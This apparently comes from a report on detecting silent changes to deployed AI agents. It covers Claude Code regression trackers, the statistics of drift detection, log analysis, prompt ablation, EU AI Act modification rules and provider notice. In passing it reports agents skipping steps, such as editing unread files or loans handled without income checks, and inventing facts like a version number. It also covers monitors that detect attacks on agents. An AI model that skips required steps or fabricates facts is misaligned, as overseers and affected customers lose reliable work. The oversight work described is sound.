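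There is little research on this. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern. Of these, 105 focus on behavior and only 14 on whether a validation stays valid over time. Most of the practical evidence comes from users of coding agents, whose work can be scored automatically by software tests. Some users give the agent the same kind of test every day, and others compare logs of real use from different periods.

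### A daily test of Claude Code

MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the AI companies, has Claude Code attempt 50 programming tasks a day and publishes the share completed. Anthropic's 2025 server faults prompted the project, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark whose public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

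The tracker runs the ordinary version of Claude Code with no harness of its own, so an edit to the product's prompt or default settings should affect the tracker the same way it affects customers. But the tracker always uses the newest release and model, so an announced update can also change its results.

With only 50 tasks, one day's score is very noisy. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists how far the pass rate has to move before the tracker calls a change significant. A real drop of exactly that size would cross the line only about half the time, so the drop that the tracker could reliably detect is larger:

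| Runs | Period | Change that counts as significant | Drop detected about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One day | 13.8 points | 20 points |
| 350 | One week | 4.8 points | 7 points |
| 1,400 | Four weeks | 2.3 points | 3 points |

These thresholds appear to treat the normal pass rate as exactly known, which is optimistic.

In spring 2026 the tracker's results did little to support users' complaints. On April 6, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that it was "reporting Nominal." The lower reasoning effort and the bug that discarded earlier reasoning were both active that day. *Claude Regressions*, an unsigned summary, reports that MarginLab's average fell from 57% to 55% over the spring. If that is right, the drop did not exceed the four-week threshold.

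The tracker had even less chance of catching the length limits in Claude Code's system prompt, because the limits lasted only four days, or 200 runs. If they lowered the pass rate by three percentage points, the chance of a statistically significant result was about 14%. The limits also arrived on the same day as a better model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* gives each new model its own baseline, the median pass rate over its first 14 days. These baselines are about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7. The rule is sensible, but the harmful length limits were active for the first four of Opus 4.7's 14 days, so that model's baseline may be slightly too low.

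Brown also reports that Claude Code later fell to about 52%, which he calls a real drift. He might be right, but 95 days of noisy scores would probably include a bad stretch anyway, and Brown sells a service that lets customers switch between models.

Cost is another obstacle to daily tests. A smaller tracker, daily-bench, cost $5 a day to run and ended after 40 days.

### How many runs it takes to detect a small drop

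Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks before an edit and 57% afterward. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate, can estimate the number of runs from this formula:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
  = 7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.03²
  ≈ 4,200 runs on each side
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% cutoff for a change in either direction, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms in square brackets measure how much results vary from run to run. The formula squares the difference between the pass rates, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many runs.

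At 50 runs a day, 4,200 runs take about 85 days. All three 2026 changes to Claude Code lasted less than half that long.

### Comparing the same tasks in pairs

The formula assumes that every run uses a fresh task, so part of the noise comes from some tasks being harder than others. An auditor can remove that part by giving the agent the same tasks on both dates.

Suppose the agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 60 on the day of the verification and 52 today. If the tasks were different on the two days, the p-value would be about 25%, which is weak evidence of a change. Now suppose the tasks were the same, and 10 went from success to failure while 2 went from failure to success. The other 88 had the same result both times, so they can be ignored. If nothing has changed, each of the 12 switches is equally likely to go in either direction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10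 to 2 is then 158 in 4,096, or 3.9%.

Pairing also shortens the 85 days. Suppose the agent always completes 50 of the 100 tasks, never completes 30, and completes the other 20 half the time. That gives the same 60% pass rate. The edit then lowers the chance on those 20 tasks to 35%, for an overall rate of 57%. Only the 20 uncertain tasks add noise, so the calculation becomes

```
n = 7.84 × 0.20 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.03²
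  ≈ 830 runs on each side
```

which takes 17 days. If the auditor ran only the 20 uncertain tasks, about 170 runs on each side would be enough, or less than four days. It would be a mistake to drop all the easy tasks, though, because a serious fault might break something the agent has always been able to do. The bank could find the uncertain tasks by running each one ten times on the day of the verification.

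The saving depends on how many tasks are uncertain, and the result applies only to the tasks in the set.

Comparing scores from different sets of tasks can produce a false alarm. On April 12, 2026, the testing project BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen 15 points on its benchmark and called the model "nerfed." VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026) reports that the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both tests, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that drop came from a single answer.

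### What a pass rate leaves out

An agent's work can pass automated tests and still be poor. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares automated scores with the judgment of the software's maintainers. Human judgment is also noisy. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the benchmark's own reference solutions, so METR measures the agents' work relative to that figure.

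Having people review a sample of the work is useful but slow. Recording how the agent reached each result takes less effort and can supplement these reviews. MarginLab's tracker, for example, records tokens, cost, running time and tool calls. If the loan assistant still completed its test applications correctly but needed twice as many credit lookups, something would probably have changed.

### Comparing logs of real use

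An agent's logs contain the same kinds of measurements for real work, and the agent has already produced them, so there is no extra bill for test runs. The bank could compare this month's figures with those from the weeks after the verification:

| What to measure | Coding agent | Loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tool calls | File reads per edit | Credit lookups per application |
| Skipped steps | Edits to files it has not read | Forms filled in without an income check |
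| Refusals | Tasks it declines or hands back | Applications it declines to assess |
| Cost and length | Tokens per session | Tokens per application |
| Corrections | Users interrupting it | Underwriters overruling it |

Tracking usage per request can reveal faults that pass rates miss. The bug that made Claude Code discard its reasoning also prevented it from reusing stored input, so each request used more of the customer's allowance. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that customers were reaching their usage limits too fast.

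The clearest evidence comes from log entries that record a setting almost directly. VentureBeat describes a user who examined nearly 120,000 requests from two machines and concluded that Claude Code had begun storing input for five minutes instead of an hour. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed that the company made a change on March 6, but said it was intentional and disputed that it made the product worse.

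The bank should compare whole sessions rather than individual tool calls, because calls within a session depend on one another. In a permutation test, this means shuffling sessions between the two periods. Testing more measures, like repeating a test, raises the chance of a false alarm. For example, *claude vitals*, a tool for Claude Code users, compares 20 measures for the seven days before and after a change, which would produce frequent false alarms at a 5% cutoff.

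The bank can also check the assistant's actions against written limits, which requires no earlier logs. Li and colleagues built such a system for agents on supercomputers. It records the files an agent opens and the network addresses it contacts, and compares them with a list of what the agent's task allows. In their tests, it detected all four kinds of attack and raised no false alarms on normal work. The limits alone detected 75% of the attacks, and detecting the rest required a list of known attack patterns. A limit could block the loan assistant from opening other customers' files. But limits would not detect that the assistant had stopped checking incomes, unless the bank had also listed the steps the assistant must take.

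### 6,852 sessions of Claude Code

The best-known comparison of an agent's logs began as a complaint on GitHub. On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, wrote there that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. The full text, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), was written by Claude from the logs and covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1.

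| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These shifts are large and all in the same direction. An agent that edits a file without reading it is more likely to break the surrounding code. Users also interrupted the agent far more often.

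Some of the other evidence is weaker. One script, triggered by phrases such as "should I continue?", stopped Claude Code from quitting early. It fired 173 times between March 8 and 25 and never before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to this behavior, so it may just not have been running earlier. A fairer test would search the old transcripts for the same phrases. The analysis also reports a 642% rise in the word "simplest" in the user's own messages. Given the word counts, that is about 4 uses before March 8 and 19 afterward.

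### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic later confirmed that Claude Code had become worse and named three causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) finds that the symptoms in the logs closely match those causes. The dates match less well, because reads per edit had already fallen from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The bug that discarded reasoning appeared on March 26, so it overlaps only the last week of the data, and the length limits came two weeks after the data ended. Only the lower default effort could explain much of what the logs show, and only from March 4.

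Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team offered a possible explanation for what happened in February. On February 9, the product had switched to "adaptive thinking," in which the model decides how long to reason. In another post, Cherny examined five transcripts from a user whose sessions were all set to high effort. On the turns where the model invented facts, such as a version number, it had not reasoned at all. This suggests a fourth cause, missing from Anthropic's account of the three changes, although five transcripts are too few to show how common the problem was.

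Cherny also rejected another of the analysis's main claims, which linked the decline to a setting that removed Claude's reasoning from the logs. He replied that the setting only hid the reasoning from view. The analysis estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from another field in the logs, which had tracked it closely while both were visible. It also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times. Anthropic's staff have denied lowering quality to manage demand, and the logs are not enough to determine whether the company did so.

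### When the users' tasks change

The activity recorded in an agent's logs can change without any change to the agent, because people give it different work. Suppose the loan assistant reads three documents for each salaried applicant and six for each self-employed one. If the share of self-employed applicants rises from 20% to 50%, the average number of documents read per applicant rises from 3.6 to 4.5, though the assistant treats every applicant as before.

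People probably give coding agents harder work as they come to trust them, and then notice more failures. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated, by comparison with freelance job postings, that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%.

Vanik's work changed a great deal during the period he analyzed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project, and in early March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. The percentages in his analysis imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the third, which was two days longer. About a quarter of March's requests came from helper agents that the main agents had started, partly to do research. If a helper read a file and the main agent then edited it, the log might count that as an edit made without reading the file. Vanik acknowledges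 the growth in work but still attributes much of the extra activity to a worse model. His analysis can't prove this, and its baseline is short because most of the January logs were lost.

The simplest correction is to compare similar cases. The bank could calculate separate averages for salaried and self-employed applicants, then weight them by each group's share on the day of the verification. In the example, this brings the overall average back to 3.6. A Claude Code user could compare only sessions on the same project. *Claude Code EAP Report*, which compares one user's sessions with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, covers 41 projects, but the user had worked on only 10 of them with both models. Even on the same project, the work may be harder in the second month because the easy problems are finished.

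### Running fixed tasks alongside real work

Fixed test tasks help because users cannot change them. If the bank runs the same test applications every week and also compares its logs, the combination of results narrows down the explanation:

| Fixed tasks | Real logs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No change large enough to detect |
| Changed | Changed | The agent has changed |
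| Unchanged | Changed | The users' work has changed, or the agent has changed in situations the tests leave out |
| Changed | Unchanged | The agent has changed in ways that real work rarely triggers, or the test setup has changed |

The bank can also estimate how much of a shift comes from the agent and how much from the applicants. Suppose tool calls per application rise from 4.0 to 5.2 in real use and from 4.0 to 4.3 on the fixed test applications. Of the 1.2 extra calls in real use, roughly 0.3 then come from the agent and the other 0.9 from the applicants. This assumes the agent's change affects test and real applications equally, which is more likely if the two are similar.

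Anonymized applications from the week of the verification would make realistic fixed tasks. They have to go through the same harness, prompt and settings as live applications, but with stand-ins for any tool that changes a record or charges a fee. The stand-ins should return the replies recorded on the day of the verification, so that a change in the credit bureau's data isn't mistaken for a change in the assistant.

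The Claude Code evidence from March and early April 2026 fits the third row of the table. MarginLab's fixed tasks showed no significant change, while Vanik's logs showed a large one. Both Vanik's work and the agent had changed, and MarginLab's benchmark was too small to detect a modest decline. The benchmark also used separate tasks, whereas Vanik ran sessions of 30 minutes or more with thousands of words of project rules. A tracker meant for users like him would need some long sessions among its fixed tasks.

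## Finding the cause and deciding whether to verify again

When a comparison with the baseline raises an alarm, the bank has to find out what changed and then decide whether its verification of the loan assistant still holds. Many organizations have no procedure for this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, drew on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected." Others said they had no agreed thresholds for starting a review and had trouble combining logs from many machines.

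### Repeating the test

The first step is to run the test again, because most alarms may be false. Suppose the bank tests the assistant once a week with a 5% false-alarm rate, the assistant changes in 2% of weeks, and the test detects 80% of the changes. Over 1,000 weeks, the bank would get 65 alarms:

```
real changes detected:  1,000 × 2% × 80% = 16
false alarms:           1,000 × 98% × 5% = 49
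```

Only about 25% of the alarms are real. If the bank repeats the test after each alarm, it will get a second alarm for about 13 of the 16 real changes and 2 or 3 of the 49 false alarms, so about 84% of the repeated alarms will be real. This assumes that the change lasts until the second test and that the second test uses new answers and a fresh part of the baseline.

Repeating the test also means dismissing about three of the 16 real changes, so the bank should keep monitoring the assistant after an alarm it can't confirm. It should save the logs before doing anything else, because a fault on the provider's servers may be gone by the next day. If the alarm suggests serious harm, such as loans approved without an income check, the bank should limit what the assistant can do during the investigation.

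### When the answers change but the hashes match

Suppose the weekly test uses 100 fictitious applicants that the credit bureau provides for testing, so the assistant makes live credit lookups. On the day of the verification, it referred 30 of them to an underwriter. This week it refers 43, because 15 applicants have switched from "clear" to "refer" and 2 have switched the other way. If nothing had changed, a split this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

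| Step | Result | What it rules out, or makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test the next day | 42 referrals | Chance, or a fault that lasted a few hours |
| Compare the hashes and the rendered prompts | All match | An edit to the prompt, settings, permissions, harness or credit policy |
| Send saved inputs directly to the model | 31 referrals | A large change to the model or the servers that run it |
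| Replace each tool's live replies with recorded ones | 30 referrals with recorded credit lookups, 43 with recorded income checks | A change in the income check |
| Read the suppliers' changelogs | The bureau began counting joint loans as debt last Thursday | An attack or an accidental fault |
| Ask the bureau | The change is permanent | A temporary trial |

The third step tests the model separately from the product built around it. On the day of the verification, the bank saved the complete text the model received before each decision, including the tools' outputs. It now sends the same text directly to the endpoint, with the same sampling and reasoning settings. If this had produced 43 referrals, the cause would have been on the model provider's side, and the bank could have skipped checking the tools.

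Anthropic made the same separation in spring 2026, when it quickly ruled out its developer interface and model servers as the cause of the complaints about Claude Code. After finding the bug that discarded Claude's reasoning, it had two of its models review the faulty code changes. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. A bank that has narrowed a problem to its harness could try a similar review.

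In the example, the fourth step identifies the credit lookup as the cause. The tool's name, description and inputs had not changed, so their hashes matched. But its replies now gave a higher total debt for applicants with joint loans, which put some of these applicants above the 40% limit.

A changelog entry is more useful once the bank has traced the shift to one tool. The bank could have read the changelogs first, since that takes only a few minutes, but suppliers make many changes, so an entry with the right date doesn't prove that the change caused the shift. The entry also gives a start date, so the bank knows which real applications to review.

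A supplier is more likely to help if the bank sends the times of the requests, the old and new replies, and the smallest example that shows the difference. The supplier may still refuse or not reply, as Chauvin and colleagues found.

A customer that bought the assistant from a vendor can't carry out most of these steps itself. It can repeat the test, look for changes in any tool calls it can see, and ask the vendor to do the rest.

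### Removing prompt lines one at a time

If the hashes don't match, a field-by-field comparison shows what changed. But an edit to the prompt may add several lines, only one of which is harmful. To find it, the bank can remove one line at a time and run the same tests on each version, a method called ablation. Anthropic found the harmful length limits in Claude Code's prompt this way.

Suppose an approved edit adds three lines to the loan assistant's prompt, and its share of correct decisions then falls from 90% to 84%. The bank tests each version on 1,000 applications:

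| Version of the prompt | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | 90% |
| With all three new lines | 84% |
| Without "Use a friendly tone" | 84% |
| Without "Explain each decision in under 50 words" | 89% |
| Without "Ask for any missing payslips" | 85% |

The difference between two of these scores typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points by chance, so only the word limit stands out. If the bank tested every line of a 40-line prompt with a 5% cutoff, about two harmless lines would appear to matter by chance, so it should retest any suspicious line on new applications.

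Removing the new lines one at a time can also miss a harmful one. If the new lines had included both a word limit and an instruction to be as brief as possible, removing either might have changed nothing, because the other would still have kept the explanations short. Anthropic reports that its length limits did damage when combined with other prompt changes. The bank should therefore also add each new line separately to the old prompt. For a ten-line edit, testing both ways takes 20 versions, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

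If the prompt has gone through many edits since the last good test, the bank can first find the edit that caused the drop. It tests the version halfway between the last good one and the current one, then repeats this within the half where the drop occurred. With 16 edits, this takes four rounds if a single edit caused the drop.

An ablation's results apply only to the model the bank tested, since another model may respond differently to the same prompt line. Anthropic now tells its engineers to apply model-specific prompt changes only to the intended model.

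### Choosing a response

Once the bank knows the cause, it has to ask whether someone with the authority to do so approved the change, and how much of the earlier verification the change affects. It helps to agree on the responses before the first alarm:

| Class of change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | An approved typo correction that leaves the answers within the tolerance | Accept it and record the new hash |
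| Approved in advance | A monthly update to the interest rates in the credit policy | Accept it if it stays within the agreed limits and passes the agreed test |
| Needs a partial retest | The credit bureau's new definition of debt | Retest the affected decisions, and have underwriters make them in the meantime |
| Needs full verification | A new model, or permission to approve loans without an underwriter | Keep the verified version running until the new one passes, or suspend the assistant if that is impossible |
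| Unauthorized | A prompt edit that skipped review | Save the evidence, roll back the edit and notify those affected, or suspend the assistant if a rollback is impossible |

A typo correction that nobody approved belongs in the last row even if the answers stay the same, because it shows that someone can edit the prompt without a review.

A partial retest saves a lot of work when a change has a limited effect. For the bureau's new definition, the bank would need to retest the assistant on applicants with joint loans, but probably not its resistance to misleading payslips. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that EU guidance on product rules similarly doesn't require a manufacturer that modifies a product to repeat tests of the aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. It is harder to know which aspects a system prompt edit leaves unaffected, because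 a line about tone can change decisions. When the bank partially retests after a prompt edit, it should therefore include a random sample of other applications.

The bank can roll back only the parts it controls. It can restore an old prompt in seconds, but it can't restore the provider's old model unless the provider still offers it. A rollback also doesn't undo decisions the assistant has already made. In the example, the bank would have to review every application since last Thursday and contact applicants whose outcome was wrong. If an outside auditor certified the assistant, the bank should tell the auditor too.

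Full suspension is often unnecessary. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, describes increasingly strong responses, from slowing an agent's tool calls to shutting it down. For the loan assistant, a sensible middle step is to let it prepare applications while underwriters make all the decisions, which would slow lending without stopping it.

### Prompt edits under the EU AI Act

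The EU's AI Act will require a new assessment of "high-risk" systems after some changes. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example of such a system, so the loan assistant would probably count as high-risk.

As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028 (Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives both new dates). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

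Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a modification, even if the same customer keeps using the system (European Commission's *Article 43*).

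The definition covers any change to an AI system, so it can include an edit to a system prompt, although it doesn't mention prompts. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. Schnurr suggests that official guidance list the changes that may affect compliance, and his own list includes "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities." This proposal is not law. The think tank that published it received support or input for the series from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in how strict the guidance is.

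It is less clear whether raising the loan assistant's debt limit from 40% to 45% would count. Schnurr discusses a similar case in which a company uses a vendor's settings screen to lower the score that job applicants need to reach a shortlist. The system may then pose different risks even though nobody has changed its code or training data, and he leaves open whether it needs a new assessment. A provider could avoid the question by having the first assessment cover debt limits from 35% to 45%, because a later change within that range would not be a substantial modification. However, the provider would have to test the whole range, which makes the first assessment more expensive.

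If the bank substantially modifies an assistant it bought from a vendor, the bank legally becomes the provider and has to carry out the new assessment itself.

Small edits may together change the system a great deal, even if none of them counts as substantial on its own. Schnurr suggests periodically reassessing their combined effect, which the bank could do by comparing the current system with its original baseline.

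Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, so that they notice when a system needs correcting. Providers must write a monitoring plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance with a template for it by September 2, 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*). That is only three months before the duties begin for systems like the loan assistant. This monitoring might reveal a prompt edit that made the assistant's decisions worse, but Article 72 does not require providers to compare prompts or use any other particular method.

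### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before they happen. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what the risks are. Once the FDA has authorized the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. An edit to a system prompt is covered if it fits the plan. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to work out whether the edit needs a new submission.

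The loan assistant is not a medical device, but the bank could write a similar plan. The plan could allow staff to reword the assistant's explanations if its decisions on a fixed set of 500 applications stay within the tolerance. Adding a new tool would fall outside the plan and need a separate review.

An update that follows its change control plan can still cause problems in other systems. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses those estimates to decide when to alert the ward. An update covered by the first system's plan makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. But the alert system was tested with the old estimates, so it may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. If the loan assistant's output feeds another system, the bank's plan should include a test of that system too.

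### Monitoring that does not rely on the agent

Bengio and colleagues come closest to recommending monitoring that can detect a silent change. Their principle of "runtime assurance" calls for checks on whether a running agent still has the properties it had when its developers validated it. The checks must run independently of the agent and not rely on its reports. The hourly hash comparison from a separate machine would meet this condition, but asking the loan assistant whether its prompt had changed would not.

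The principle is mainly about memory and other information that an agent gathers as it works, and it doesn't specifically mention prompt edits. Another of the report's principles calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing agents. A company that followed it would need to decide which prompt edits require a new test. The report is scientific advice, so nobody has to follow either principle. NIST's report isn't binding either. It describes the obstacles to monitoring but sets no rules for prompt edits or other changes.

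### How much notice providers should give

Customers want advance notice of changes so that they can test them. Participants at the NIST workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check that new features complied with their policies before the features went live. If the bank needs two weeks to retest the loan assistant and learns about a change only on the day it takes effect, it will have an untested assistant for two weeks.

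Providers sometimes have good reasons to make a change without advance notice. When xAI switched off Grok Build's uploads of users' code in July 2026, 30 days' notice would have meant another month of uploads. Anthropic withdrew the length limits in Claude Code's prompt as soon as it found that they made the product worse, and few customers would have wanted it to wait. Advance notice of a new filter against abuse could also give attackers time to prepare.

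These are good arguments for making urgent changes immediately, but they do not justify keeping the changes secret afterward. xAI could have announced the end of the uploads the same day. A provider that blocks a new form of abuse can give the date and the affected product without explaining how the filter works. In a few cases even that might warn an attacker, which could justify delaying the announcement by some days.

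Providers can also argue that they make too many changes to announce them all, and that customers would soon stop reading the notices. A version number returned with every answer would help, because the bank's software could check it automatically. But the number should change only when the provider changes something that could affect the answers. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` field varies too much for this.

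The AI Act does little to settle the dispute. Schnurr finds that it contains little guidance on how companies should tell one another about modifications. It does not appear to require a company that modifies someone else's system to inform the original provider. He adds that a provider with many customers often can't see how each of them uses its model. This strengthens the case for notice, because a provider that doesn't know about the loan assistant can't judge whether a fix will affect it.

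Companies are slowly getting better at voluntarily announcing changes. Anthropic has set up an account on X to explain its product decisions, and plans longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make Claude less capable. Gradual releases limit the damage from a bad change, but two customers may then be using different versions on the same day. Rao and colleagues report that companies have little incentive to share information about incidents and regard much of it as proprietary.

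For now, the bank's best option is probably to put notice terms in its contracts. For planned changes, it could ask for 30 days' notice and access to the old version during that time, which would leave about two weeks to fix any problems found in the retest. For urgent fixes, it could ask for same-day notice. Keeping two versions running costs the provider money, so the bank may have to pay more for these terms. The provider should also be free to withdraw the old version early if that version has a serious security flaw.
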